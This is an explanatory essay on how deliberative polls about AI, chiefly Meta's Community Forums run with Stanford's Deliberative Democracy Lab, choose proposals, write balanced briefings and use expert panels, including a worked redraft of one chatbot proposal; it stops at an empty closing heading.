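# Briefing materials and expert panels in deliberative polls on AI

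## How a deliberative poll on AI works and where participants get their information

In a deliberative poll, the organisers survey a sample of the public for their opinions on a subject, give them a briefing, have them discuss the subject in small groups, let them question a panel of experts, and then survey the same people again. The briefing is written, video or chatbot material that gives background facts, the policy proposals participants will rate, and arguments for and against each one. James Fishkin, who directs the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University, originated the method in 1988. The lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* counts more than 150 such polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, on subjects from Korean unification to the future of a football stadium in Poznań.

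Since 2022 Meta has run a series of these polls with the Stanford lab, called Community Forums, on how its newer technologies should behave. The series began with virtual worlds and moved on to chatbots, AI agents (systems that plan and act on a user's behalf) and AI glasses. Several other technology companies joined for a poll on agents in 2025. According to Meta (2026), the results inform its product and policy decisions. For many participants the subject is fairly new. In the US poll on AI wearables, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) found that 57.9% of participants spent no time on an ordinary day using AI tools for work or school. Much of what such people learn before the second survey comes from material and speakers the organisers chose, so it matters what the briefing covers and who sits on the panel.

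### What Fishkin designed the method to show

Conventional polls collect impressions that people picked up from headlines. Social scientists trace this weakness to "rational ignorance". One person's opinion rarely changes a policy, so few people have a reason to spend time studying one. Fishkin wanted to know what the same public would think if it had studied the issue. The lab claims that the changes in opinion measured by the second survey show what conclusions the public would reach if it had the opportunity to become more informed and engaged.

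That claim depends on conditions such as moderated discussion, a vetted and balanced briefing, and panels of experts with competing views. *America in One Room*, from CDDRL, the Stanford research centre that houses the lab, lists these conditions in describing a US poll on democratic reform. Balance here means fairly stating the best arguments for each competing position, although people disagree about what exactly that requires.

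The public at large never gets the briefing, so nobody can directly check the claim that a deliberative poll shows what an informed public would think. The claim holds only if the participants resemble the public and get a fair picture of the subject. If a briefing on AI glasses left out the objections of bystanders who do not want strangers to film them, the second survey would record what people think after reading an incomplete case, not the opinion of an informed public. A defender of the method can reply that participants bring their own arguments and can ask an expert about whatever the briefing missed. Whether they do so often enough to make up for a poor briefing depends on the procedure, which in the AI forums differs in some respects from Fishkin's original.

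### The steps in order

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the number of people at each stage of Meta's October 2023 forum on chatbots. The polling firm YouGov first surveyed 16,344 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States and asked whether they would join an online discussion. About a third, 5,476 people, were interested. Of these, 3,974 received an invitation and 1,502 went into a control group, whose members answer both surveys but get no briefing, discussion or expert session. In the end, 1,545 people took part and 1,108 controls completed the second survey.

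The lab describes the method in general as using a random, representative sample, but YouGov's panels are opt-in. The firm weights the answers so that the sample matches the population on characteristics such as age, gender and education. Chang and colleagues conclude that the results generalise to each country's population. However, this weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences between the third who were interested in spending a weekend discussing chatbots and the two thirds who were not.

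Participants then received the briefing. The 2023 agenda had 38 proposals, single policy statements that participants discuss and rate, usually from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). Each came with background and pros and cons, and the organisers also supplied video versions. For the wearables poll of November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab added a chatbot that contained only the briefing and did not answer unrelated questions. The lab reports that 56.5% of the US participants used it.

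Participants then met in small groups on the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, video-call software that Fishkin's lab built with Stanford's Crowdsourced Democracy Team, under the computer scientist Ashish Goel. The software takes the place of the trained human moderators who run the groups in Fishkin's original design. It manages the queue of speakers, prompts people who have not spoken, intervenes when someone is uncivil, and moves the group from one proposal to the next. Near the end of a discussion, it also helps the group write questions for the experts.

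The groups put those questions to the expert panel in a plenary session, which all the groups attend. Discussions and plenaries alternate, so participants can use what they heard from the experts in their next discussion. Afterwards, the participants and the control group answer the original questions again.

The control group is there because opinions about AI may shift for reasons that have nothing to do with the event, such as a news story in the same week. Analysts subtract its change from the participants' change, a calculation called difference in differences:

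effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

If participants' average rating of a proposal rose by 0.8 points and the controls' by 0.3, the estimated effect of the event would be 0.5. That figure combines the effects of the briefing, the discussion and the experts. The comparison is also not a clean experiment. Of the people the organisers invited in 2023, 38.9% took part, while 73.8% of the control group finished the second survey. People who give up a weekend may well be more willing to change their minds than people who fill in a second questionnaire, and subtracting the controls' change does not remove that difference.

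### The AI polls so far

The table lists the main polls from 2022 to 2025. The metaverse forum, which had more than 6,300 participants according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, dealt with bullying and harassment in virtual worlds. It only touches on AI, but it was Meta's first with the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. Two of the polls had no company backing. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs held one in 2024 with the lab and a Taiwanese university, according to the lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*. The lab itself organised the other, on the proposals in Colorado's AI law. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, that law regulates algorithms that make or shape decisions about people, in areas such as housing and health care, and does not regulate generative AI.

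Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) gives the questions and the sample for the AI agents poll, which six companies backed. The wearables poll ran separately in the United States and in India, where participants deliberated in Hindi, according to a second report from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026).

| Date | Main question | Countries | Participants | Sponsor or organiser | Source |
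|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | What to do about bullying and harassment in the metaverse | 32 countries | More than 6,300 | Meta | Stanford CDDRL |
| October 2023 | What principles should guide generative AI's engagement with users | Brazil, Germany, Spain, US | 1,545 | Meta | Chang and colleagues |
| March 2024 | How large platforms should use AI to protect information integrity, and who should supervise them | Taiwan | 447 | Ministry of Digital Affairs | Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab |
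| October 2024 | How AI agents should personalise their help and interact with users | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | Meta | Meta |
| October 2025 | Whether to adopt the proposals in Colorado's AI law | US, with a separate Colorado sample | 202 and 52 | Stanford lab | Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab |
| November 2025 | How people should use AI agents, and where they see most value in them | US, India | 503 | Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal | Meta |
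| November 2025 | How AI wearables change expectations of privacy, and who should set the rules | US, India | 319 and 261 | Meta | Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (US), Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (India) |

The size or makeup of some samples is uncertain. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* (2026) gives 550 participants, 300 American and 250 Indian, while the two Stanford reports give 580. In Taiwan, Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, put the total at 450 and said that it included more than 100 media practitioners. If so, the sample combined a cross-section of the public with a sizeable professional group.

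The table leaves out a student event held in Houston in December 2025 because, according to Close Up's *NextGen Houston Impact Report* (2026), its 206 participants were high-school students from independent schools. The table may soon need to include another industry forum, which Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, announced in Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI* for later in 2026, with more companies. The 2025 forum was still the only industry forum in the list of technology polls on the lab's page for a July 2026 symposium, *Understanding AI Adoption*.

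### One session, as an observer saw it

Democracy Technologies, a news site on digital participation, sent an observer to the chatbot forum on 28 and 29 October 2023. Participants received a 50-page information pack beforehand that explained the forum's purpose, the basics of how chatbots work, and the topics for discussion. They met for one session of about three hours each day. On the first day they discussed how chatbots should give guidance and advice, and on the second day they discussed how chatbots should interact with people and help people interact with others.

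The platform assigned participants to rooms of 8 to 12. No human moderator was present, so a video introduced each phase and a voice that sounded recorded announced the topic. Participants clicked a button to join a queue to speak, and each turn lasted at most 45 seconds. The software transcribed the conversation live, flagged language that might offend, and prompted quieter participants to contribute.

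In one room, participants discussed a proposal that informed users should be free to use chatbots however they like, including for romantic relationships. The first speaker said this was fine as long as users knew what they were dealing with, and cited the film *Her*, in which a lonely man falls in love with a voice assistant. Another found the idea creepy, but added on reflection that it might be a less harmful alternative to prostitution. The film and the comparison probably didn't come from an information pack, so participants seem to bring in material of their own.

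Many participants did not realise they could end their turn before their 45 seconds ran out, so their groups sat in silence until the time was up. Some kept their cameras off and said nothing despite repeated nudges, and some were unsure why Meta was consulting them. Each day ended with a plenary in which six AI experts answered questions the groups had voted for.

The observer saw only a few of the roughly 130 to 190 rooms needed to hold 1,545 participants in groups of 8 to 12. (The article says "over 800" participants, well below that official count.) Two three-hour sessions allowed roughly nine and a half minutes for each of the 38 proposals, before subtracting time for the plenaries. One round of full 45-second turns in a room of ten takes seven and a half minutes, so on average most people could speak about once on each proposal. That left little time for a group to work out arguments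 missing from the briefing, though people who had read the pack closely could have arrived with some.

### Four channels, and who controls each

Participants get information from the briefing, the wording of the proposals, the other participants and the experts. The sponsor, the lab and the participants have different degrees of control over each source.

Meta, the sponsor, says that it develops the educational materials with the Stanford lab and other outside experts. An advisory committee then checks them for accuracy and balance. The videos and the chatbot are also part of the briefing, because they repeat or rearrange the same content. A participant who asks the chatbot a question is still getting her information from the briefing, though she may feel that she is doing independent research.

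Participants also get information from the proposals themselves. Someone who reads that AI glasses should "figure out what to capture" but ask permission first learns that such a product is conceivable and where its designers see the choice. Democracy Technologies reports that Meta's generative AI and governance teams set the discussion topics for the 2023 forum together with the Stanford team. The control group reads the proposals too, since they make up much of both surveys. If slanted wording raises everyone's rating by a point in both groups and both surveys, the difference in differences will not detect it.

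Discussion is the source of information that organisers control least, because nobody scripts the other participants. They still have some influence over it, since the lab's software sets the order of topics and the length of turns. In 2023, according to Chang and colleagues, the software also took groups through the pros and cons along with the proposals, so the briefing's arguments came up again during the discussion.

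In the expert sessions, groups of participants choose the questions and the organisers choose who answers them. In both the chatbot forum and the wearables poll, the advisory committee that had vetted the briefing also provided many of the experts. Meta asks its panelists to clarify contested issues, correct misinformation from the discussions and present new trade-offs. Presenting new trade-offs adds arguments that may not be in the briefing.

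Participants also get information from outside these four sources. Between the two surveys in 2023, the share who said they had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose in every country, with increases ranging from 7.3 percentage points in Germany to 12.3 in Brazil. Chang and colleagues count this as a result of the deliberations. If the answers are accurate, some participants tried a chatbot before they gave their final ratings, and no committee had reviewed what they learned from it.

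## Deciding what the briefing covers and wording the proposals

Before anyone writes the briefing's arguments, the drafters of a deliberative poll have to turn a broad question into a list of proposals that people can rate. They have to finish the list before the first survey, because the second survey repeats it word for word. If a small group comes up with a new idea during the deliberations, the idea has no "before" rating, so the organisers can't measure whether opinion on it changed.

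### From one question to 38 proposals

In *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI*, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the 2023 forum would give the company insight into how people want models to behave on "nuanced topics", and so inform its products and policies. Meta wanted guidance on chatbot behaviour, which its own engineers can change. That purpose excludes questions a parliamentary committee might begin with, such as whether children should have chatbots or who is liable when one gives dangerous advice.

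Democracy Technologies reported that Meta's generative AI and governance teams and the Stanford lab gave each day of discussion its own question, under the overall question of what principles should guide generative AI's engagement with users. Each day's question was divided into narrower ones, and Chang and colleagues arrange the results by these twelve narrower questions. They include whether a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot, which sources it should draw on, how humanlike it should be, and whether people may use it for romantic relationships. Each of these questions has two to seven proposals, for a total of 38, not counting two questions that only asked participants to place themselves on a scale.

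Nearly all of the twelve proposals concern the relationship between a chatbot and the adult using it, and none is about age limits, liability or enforcement. Meta also picked the four countries, all of which have many Meta users.

### A ladder of three proposals

One of the twelve questions was whether chatbots should use a person's past conversations. All three proposals under it had chatbots using the conversations "to offer the best user experience", and they differed only in the condition attached:

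- even if the user is not informed
- if the user is informed
- if the user is informed and can also look at the chat history and delete it

All three proposals let the company use the data, but each one after the first adds another protection for the user. People who like the second proposal have little reason to dislike the third, because the drafters mentioned no drawback to deletion, such as a chatbot forgetting a user's nut allergy. Many participants will also find the third quite considerate after reading the first, in which a company uses people's conversations without telling them. The third got the highest average rating in all four countries, though most of the increase came between the first proposal and the second.

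The ladder also limits what analysts can conclude. Chang and colleagues write that participants favoured transparency and user agency over their data, but the proposals differed only in those two respects. A participant who gave the third proposal a 9 might have given a 10 to a chatbot that remembers nothing. Someone who gave all three a 0 might have wanted no memory at all, memory that stays off until the user turns it on, or a law. The table lists the three proposals alongside others the drafters could have added.

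| Option | Does the chatbot use past conversations? | What the user can do | Among the 2023 proposals on past conversations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use without notice | Yes | Nothing, since she doesn't know | Yes |
| Use with notice | Yes | Stop using the chatbot | Yes |
| Use with notice and deletion | Yes | Delete the history afterwards | Yes |
| Off by default | Only if she turns it on | Decide beforehand | No |
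| No retention | No | Nothing to manage | No |
| Legal ban or limit | As far as the law allows | Rely on the regulator | No |

In Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*, Fishkin said the forum showed which uses of AI the public would and would not allow after considering them. Participants could reject three ways of using data from past conversations, but they had no way to support not using it.

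The drafters did include such an option in the next question, on whether chatbots should use people's online activity to personalise their answers. One proposal was that chatbots should prioritise standardised responses that do not rely on user data, and majorities in all four countries supported it after deliberating. Majorities also supported personalisation with the user's permission. People can evidently approve of both, which the organisers learned only because they had listed both. The proposal for standardised responses doesn't fill the gap in the earlier question, however, since a company could give everybody standard answers and still store every conversation.

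Between these two questions, the drafters also changed the wording from a user who is "informed" to one who gives "permission". A company can inform people with a line in a notice, but if it needs their permission, they can refuse. Chang and colleagues blur this distinction when they discuss humanlike chatbots. They conclude that user consent was important to participants, but the two proposals on that subject mention only whether the user is informed.

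### What AI glasses may capture

The 2025 forum on AI glasses had a similar series of proposals, each giving the wearer more control than the last. In the first of the three listed by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, the glasses always process the wearer's surroundings and automatically determine when to capture something. In the second, they identify what to capture but interrupt the wearer to request permission. In the third, the wearer controls when the AI is processing, and it captures only what the wearer directs it to.

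Again, the last proposal gives the user the most control. The drafters included a drawback in the second proposal ("interrupt my experience") but none in the third, although a wearer who has to start every recording herself will miss whatever happens before she starts it.

All three proposals are in the first person, so participants rated them as wearers. A bystander might prefer glasses that record only with the consent of the people in view, or that cannot record at all in a changing room. Some participants objected that constant capture disrespects people who may not want it. But none of the proposals dealt with bystanders' consent, so participants could express this objection only by rating constant capture lower. The forum presented the same three proposals a second time, for a future ten years away in which many people wear such glasses, and again offered none about bystanders' consent.

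Stanford CDDRL's *AI Wearables* describes the forum as a way to learn about "user controls and societal expectations". A separate set of proposals on societal expectations covered who should decide how people use the glasses in public, at work or school, and in private. The options were people themselves, companies, governments, the AI assistant on the glasses and, where relevant, the workplace or school. Another proposal was to have no rules. These proposals offered a much wider range than the capture proposals, but the range was still lopsided. Participants could support having no rules or letting governments decide, but they could not support a ban on recording in public.

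### When a statute supplies the list

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab took the proposals for its October 2025 national deliberation from Colorado's AI act. They covered AI in the workplace, health care and housing, consumer rights, and the legal responsibilities of developers and "deployers", the organisations that use an AI system to make decisions about people. The control groups had 273 members nationally and 67 in Colorado. The Colorado sample had only 52 participants, so a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, twice that of the national sample.

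The items in a statute differ from product questions. According to SIIA's *Colorado Enacts Expansive AI Consumer Protection Bill, But More Work Is Needed*, a summary from a software industry association, the act requires deployers to keep a risk management policy and to assess a high-risk system's impact every year and after each substantial change. Deployers must also tell consumers when such a system is involved in an important decision, and consumers have a right to an explanation if the decision goes against them.

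Participants therefore judge what the law should demand of companies from the perspective of people affected by AI. A tenant rejected by a landlord's software, for example, has probably never seen the software, and no user setting would help her.

Rejecting a legislative proposal also has a clear meaning. If a participant opposes annual impact assessments, she thinks the law should not require them, and a legislator can strike the clause. A company that gets low ratings for every option on a ladder, however, learns that people dislike those options but not what they would like instead.

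A list taken from a statute is public, so a poll's sponsor cannot quietly tailor it to a product, but it also contains the legislators' compromises. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, thinks the bill's sponsor probably included the act's detailed list of excluded technologies partly to gain stakeholder support. The act also applied to developers and deployers of any size, with limited exemptions for small deployers, and Colorado's governor worried about the effect on innovation. If a drafter copies the statute, participants will judge only the existing exemption, so finding out whether the public shares the governor's worry requires a second version with a wider one.

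Statutes can also change. Colorado's legislature passed the act in 2024 and later delayed enforcement from February to the end of June 2026, according to Government Technology, so participants were rating duties that no company yet had to meet. A federal lawsuit then led to a stay of enforcement, which Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) attributes to the likelihood that a new bill would supersede the act. Colorado repealed and replaced the act in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Submits Comments to Inform Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Rulemaking*. The law that gave the list its practical relevance lasted only months after the event, but legislators elsewhere can still learn from what participants thought of a duty to explain decisions.

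### Malkin's objection and the case for a narrow agenda

Canning Malkin, an independent researcher and a founding member of the Global Citizens' Assembly Network, told Democracy Technologies that governments rarely approach deliberation as neutral parties. She argues that the political setting imposes the most important limits on a deliberation "before experts and participants are even selected". In her view, agenda-setting raises the question of who holds power and how they want others to perceive it. *Agenda-setting in Transnational and Global Citizens' Assemblies* (Malkin, Maier and Alnemr, 2023) examines how overt and subtle influences shaped the scope and topic of four such assemblies.

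Her remark about the ceiling was about governments, but it applies at least as well to a company that chooses both the subject and the timing of a consultation. It also shows the limits of later safeguards. An advisory committee can make sure that the arguments for and against each step of a ladder are accurate and fair, but the briefing will still cover only three ways of using people's conversations. Participants won't rate a fourth, even if an expert mentions one in answer to a question.

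The organisers' first argument for a narrow agenda is that it produces more useful findings. Clegg wanted findings that could inform product decisions, and a company can do more with a rating of a specific behaviour than with a general wish for responsible AI. *Setting the agenda for climate assemblies* (2024), a paper about citizens' assemblies on climate policy that draws on interviews with 14 experts, argues that a narrower agenda gives participants more time for each proposal, so they can work out its consequences and give reasons that hold up. The paper cites research by Elstub and colleagues on the UK's climate assembly, whose organisers divided members into subgroups to cover more ground. Officials then doubted recommendations that only a few people had worked on. Long lists also make it easier for policymakers to pick what suits them, since ignoring one recommendation in a hundred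 attracts less notice than ignoring one in ten.

The same paper also reports earlier research by Parkinson, who found that tightly set agendas can build in preferences that many participants do not share, but that open agendas produce vaguer results. Only two of the 14 interviewees mainly saw assemblies as a way to disrupt existing policy, so the interviews may make narrow agendas look more widely accepted than they are.

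Usefulness is a fair reason to leave a legal ban off Meta's 2023 list, since Meta cannot enact one, but it doesn't justify leaving out a chatbot that keeps nothing, which Meta could build. The list was also long for the time available. Finland's climate assembly appraised 14 government proposals, while the chatbot forum covered 38 in two three-hour sessions. Forum participants had few options on each question and little time to consider them. Six questions with a full range of options would probably have served them better than twelve.

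A narrow agenda is also easier to justify when the sponsor has promised to respond to the results. Democracy Technologies reports that Meta had no prior agreement on follow-up, so participants accepted the company's list without such a promise.

### Choices for the drafter

A drafter first has to settle who may add proposals. If only the sponsor and the lab can, the list will tend to follow the sponsor's plans. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) tests a process that instead builds the policy from what the public says. Participants join large online dialogues, and an algorithm looks for statements that appeal across groups that otherwise differ. GPT-4 turns these points of consensus into draft clauses, which experts and the public refine before a final vote. The sponsor no longer writes the first draft, but a method that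 searches for consensus may drop the sharply different options that a deliberative poll is meant to test.

As a cheaper middle course, the organisers could invite suggestions from a few dozen members of the public and some known critics of the product before the first survey, and publish any suggestions they reject, with their reasons. The list would still be final in time for the "before" ratings.

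Whether to include a "none of these" option depends on whether people choose one option or rate each proposal separately. In 2023, participants chose one of four options for how often a chatbot should disclose that it is a bot, ranging from every response to never. "None of these" fits easily into that format. It has no obvious place where people rate each proposal, and it would lump together those who want no data use with those who want no restrictions. It is better to state the refusal as a separate proposal, such as "AI chatbots should not keep past conversations". Each added proposal leaves less time for the others, so the drafter may have to cut one, often the middle option in a graded series.

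Piloting the wording takes little effort, and two of the 2023 proposals on romantic relationships suggest that it would have helped. One would let users who are informed use chatbots in any way they like, "including romantic relationships". The other would let users interact with chatbots in any way they desire "within legal bounds", whether or not they are informed. After deliberation, the second proposal had more support in every country, by 26 percentage points in Brazil, even though it protects users less. The likely reason is that it mentions the law and leaves out romance. If so, the ratings are weak evidence of whether participants cared about users being informed.

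Another proposal treated peer-reviewed science and discussions in major press outlets as a single kind of source, so a participant who trusted journals but not newspapers had no good way to rate it. A drafter can find such problems by asking about twenty people to read each proposal and explain in their own words what they would be agreeing to. For the 2023 forum, this would have meant testing the proposals in Portuguese, German, Spanish and English, because a translator can easily turn "informed" into something closer to "asked".

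## Writing the background and the arguments for and against

Once the proposals are final, the drafters write the rest of the briefing, which consists of facts about the technology and arguments for and against each proposal. The information pack for the 2023 chatbot forum had 50 pages for 38 proposals, so even with no general background, each proposal had at most about a page and a third. The 2022 metaverse forum had 56 proposals, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab*. With so many proposals, drafters have to pick a few arguments for each side and leave out the rest.

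### What the briefings contained

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's page on the October 2025 deliberation about Colorado's AI act links to both the briefing materials and the final report, so readers can compare what participants concluded with what they had read. This is harder for Meta's forums. The lab's results page for the 2024 forum, *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI*, has headings for press releases, reports and media coverage but none for briefing materials. The table of contents of Chang and colleagues' report on the 2023 forum doesn't list the briefing either. Most of what Meta and the lab have published about these briefings describes their structure.

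The US briefing for the wearables forum defined frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) and AI wearables. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, it also covered the technology's uses and limitations and gave pros and cons for each proposal. The lab's description doesn't show how strongly the drafters worded the cons or whether they mentioned bystanders.

The lab did publish a short introduction to the 2023 forum, also titled *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI*, with German, Spanish and Portuguese versions. It first lists two benefits of chatbots, that they could make people more efficient and "revolutionize the way people work". It then lists three risks: "misuse of generative AI, worker displacement, and human dependency on these tools".

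This text lists more risks than benefits and puts the risks last, which favors caution, but its wording favors the benefits. "Revolutionize" is promotional, while "worker displacement" is too abstract to make the reader picture a person. The two phrases may even describe the same event, first from the employer's point of view and then from that of the employee who lost her job. The introduction ends by telling readers that participants will discuss how technology companies should develop chatbots, which assumes that they should develop them. Although this text is a few sentences of publicity rather than a briefing, it shows that counting benefits and risks reveals little about balance.

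### What drafters can mean by balance

Meta and its partners have used several terms for the standard that a briefing should meet. Meta's *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) reports that outside advisers vetted the metaverse materials for "neutrality". Meta now describes "objective, unbiased education" as a key part of its forums, while Stanford CDDRL uses "balance and accuracy" for the industry forum on agents. These aims differ. A neutral text takes no side, which a drafter can achieve by leaving out arguments altogether, whereas a balanced text can include highly partisan arguments if it also presents the other side's. Drafters who aim for balance still have to decide what should be equal between the sides.

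The number of arguments on each side is the easiest thing to equalise, but it depends on how the drafter divides up the subject. In the wearables forum, US participants discussed glasses that determine automatically when to record. They mentioned emergencies and help for people with disabilities as reasons in favour, and the privacy of bystanders, leaks of stored footage and misuse of the data as reasons against. A drafter could list those objections as three cons or group them under "privacy" as one.

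Equal length, which is also easy to check, fails as a test of balance because some arguments take longer to explain than others. "It saves time" is complete in three words, but a reader who has never thought about stored recordings needs several sentences to see how one made today could harm her in five years. The second argument will sound vague if the drafter cuts it to the length of the first.

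Equal strength is closer to what most people want from a balanced briefing, but it's harder to measure. One way is to have respondents evaluate the arguments, as the Program for Public Consultation, a survey group at the University of Maryland, did in its survey on AI (2024). Respondents read a briefing on policy options and evaluated "strongly stated arguments" for and against each one before giving their recommendation. This was not a deliberative poll, because they had no group discussion or expert panel, but they did much the same reading as participants in one.

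Voice of the People (2024), a non-profit organisation, published slides with the arguments from an AI survey of this kind and the share of respondents who found each one convincing. One proposal would require companies to test AI programs before release. The argument against it was that the government should step in only once there is clear evidence of a problem, and that caution would raise costs and hurt innovation. Nationally, 51% of respondents found this argument convincing (49% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans).

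Such scores can help a drafter identify arguments that readers don't find convincing. If only a fifth of test readers found the case against a proposal convincing, she should ask an opponent of the proposal whether she has stated it badly. But she should not edit until both sides score the same, because one side may have the better case and she would have to weaken it. The scores also depend on what readers already think. Before the wearables forum, 54.7% of US participants opposed glasses that are always processing and automatically choose what to capture. Those participants would probably have found the arguments against the glasses convincing in almost any wording.

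A fourth possibility is to give each position weight in proportion to the evidence. This makes sense for facts. Chatbots sometimes give wrong answers, and a drafter who presents that as one of two competing opinions misleads the reader. But evidence cannot settle whether a romance with a chatbot is degrading, or how much privacy a bystander deserves. There also tends to be more evidence where someone has paid to collect it. A company can measure how often users come back to a chatbot, but possibly nobody has asked the users' spouses what they think of it. A drafter who allotted space by the number of studies would give the spouses' views very little.

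Fishkin's criterion is what he calls substantive balance, the extent to which people on one side answer the arguments that the other side offers. In the arguments on testing AI programs, for example, the case in favour ends with the claim that "AI should be treated the same" as drugs, and the case against includes the reply that AI programs are "nothing like new drugs" and mostly do tasks that people used to do. Readers can see that much of the disagreement is about whether AI resembles a drug. If one side had written only about safety and the other only about cost, readers would have had to find the point of disagreement themselves.

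This criterion has gaps too. It covers only arguments that somebody has made, so the two sides can meet it by answering each other on every point, even if neither mentions bystanders. A weak answer still counts, and the side that speaks last has an advantage. Fishkin also applies the criterion to the deliberation as a whole, including what people say in their groups. The drafter does not control those discussions and can only make a good exchange more likely by printing replies that participants can use.

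No single meaning of balance works for a whole briefing. The background should follow the evidence, because it deals with facts, and the pros and cons should meet Fishkin's criterion, because they are arguments. Counting arguments and words is a quick check for carelessness. The drafter can also use ratings from test readers to find passages that need another look, provided she doesn't treat equal ratings as the goal.

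### Forecasts, old facts and company data

A briefing on AI is harder to write than one on, say, a football stadium, because many of the relevant facts are about the future. Whether people should accept some risk from AI depends partly on how much they will gain from it, which economists disagree widely about. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) footnotes the background in a later AI questionnaire, and its sources on economic effects include the European Parliament, the economists' network CEPR, McKinsey and Goldman Sachs. McKinsey sells advice on AI and Goldman Sachs helps technology companies raise money, so both have a commercial interest in it. That doesn't make their forecasts wrong, but participants can't take that interest into account if they read only that "experts expect" large gains. A drafter should name the forecaster, add a forecast from someone who disagrees, and explain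 the assumptions behind each.

The same footnote shows how quickly the facts age. It dates all four sources to 2023, two years before the questionnaire, but the European Parliament paper's file number suggests it is from 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Readers can notice this only because the survey lists its sources.

The forums have had the same difficulty. The lab's introduction to the 2023 forum described generative AI as a technology that creates text and audio-visual content. A year later Meta held a forum on agents, which also carry out tasks, so that description no longer covered what participants had to judge. Colorado's legislature replaced the law behind the October 2025 deliberation within months.

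Old facts can also make a briefing unbalanced, because some arguments go out of date faster than others. Before the 2023 deliberations, the statement about AI that US participants agreed with most was that chatbots may misinterpret questions or give incorrect answers. A con based on a particular model's error rate goes out of date when the company releases a better model. A con about emotional dependence may take years to study, so for a long time the drafter can support it only with anecdotes. An old briefing may therefore exaggerate one weakness and understate another. At a minimum, the drafter should date each fact that could change and check it again in the last week before the event.

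Some facts are available only to the sponsor. Meta, for example, can count how many people talk to its chatbots late at night or for several hours a day, and it can test whether a warmer tone makes them stay longer. If an outside drafter asks the company for anything relevant, it can choose figures that make the product look good. It's better to write down the questions first, such as "What share of users talk to the chatbot for more than two hours a day?", and to print the answers under the company's name. If the company declines to answer, the briefing should record that too. Participants can then draw their own conclusions, or put the question to a company representative if one sits on the expert panel.

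### One proposal, drafted twice

One of the 2023 proposals was that chatbots should be as humanlike as possible if the user is informed. Both versions of the entry below are the author's illustration and do not come from any forum's briefing. A hurried first draft might look like this:

> Background: Modern chatbots can hold natural, engaging conversations. Companies can give them a name, a voice and a personality, so that talking to one feels like talking to a friend.
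>
> For: A humanlike chatbot can comfort a widower who wakes at three in the morning and has nobody to call.
>
> For: Humanlike chatbots are easier to use, because people can talk to them as they would to anyone else.
>
> Against: Critics fear that people could become addicted to machines that fake emotions.
>
> Against: Humanlike chatbots may have negative effects on some users.

This draft has two arguments on each side. The arguments in favour take 37 words and those against take 21, but the draft has more serious problems than the difference in length.

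Several words in the draft are loaded. "Natural", "engaging" and "friend" favor one side, and they appear in the background, which readers will take as fact. "Addicted" and "fake" favor the other side but make the opponents sound overwrought. The draft also states both pros directly but attributes the first con to "critics" who "fear" something, which encourages readers to see that con as a feeling.

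The arguments also differ in how specific they are. One describes a widower at three in the morning, whom readers can easily picture, while the other mentions only "negative effects on some users". The sentence about the widower also assumes that chatbots relieve loneliness, which many people doubt. According to Chang and colleagues, before the 2023 deliberations fewer than half the participants in each country agreed that people will feel less lonely with AI chatbots. The drafter can instead report that some people find comfort in a chatbot.

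Everyone in the draft is an adult who chose to use a chatbot. The proposal's own wording encourages this, because it mentions only "the user". But a small child may not understand a notice that she is talking to a machine, and a man with dementia may forget it. A user's family may see less of her. The draft also leaves out a group with a good reason to support the proposal, people who have trouble reading or typing and would rather talk. Finally, the background never explains what "as humanlike as possible" would allow or what counts as informing someone. A revised entry could read:

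> **Background (October 2023):** Developers decide how humanlike a chatbot is. They can give it a human-sounding voice, a life story, or phrases such as "I missed you". This proposal would let them make it as humanlike as they like, provided the user knows she is talking to a chatbot. It does not specify how often they must remind her. Researchers have only begun to study how years of using such chatbots affect people. **For:** Some people find it easier to talk about a worry with a chatbot that responds warmly, for example at night when nobody else is awake. If they know it is a chatbot, the choice should be theirs. **Against:** A person can know she is talking to a chatbot and still come to depend on it. She may then see less of her family and friends, who had no say in the choice. **For:** People who struggle to read or type, including some people with disabilities, may find it easier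 to talk to a chatbot that speaks as a person would. **Against:** A chatbot can speak plainly without claiming to have feelings or a past. A young child or a person with dementia may also not understand, or not remember, the notice that it is a chatbot.

The two sides now have 63 and 65 words, and each con answers the pro above it. The first pair differs on whether knowing that something is a chatbot protects people from depending on it, and the second on how humanlike a chatbot has to be before it is easy to talk to. Small groups could discuss either question for ten minutes, which is about as long as they had at the 2023 forum.

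The revised entry is still open to criticism. Opponents have the last word both times, and a supporter could fairly ask for a reply or for the order to alternate. The entry also leaves out people who enjoy a humanlike character as entertainment, as others enjoy a novel, and workers whose jobs consist largely of talking to people, such as call-centre staff. With a page and a third per proposal, there might be room for one more pair of arguments. The drafter shouldn't decide alone which group gets it, which is one reason an outside committee checks the text.

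### Translation and video

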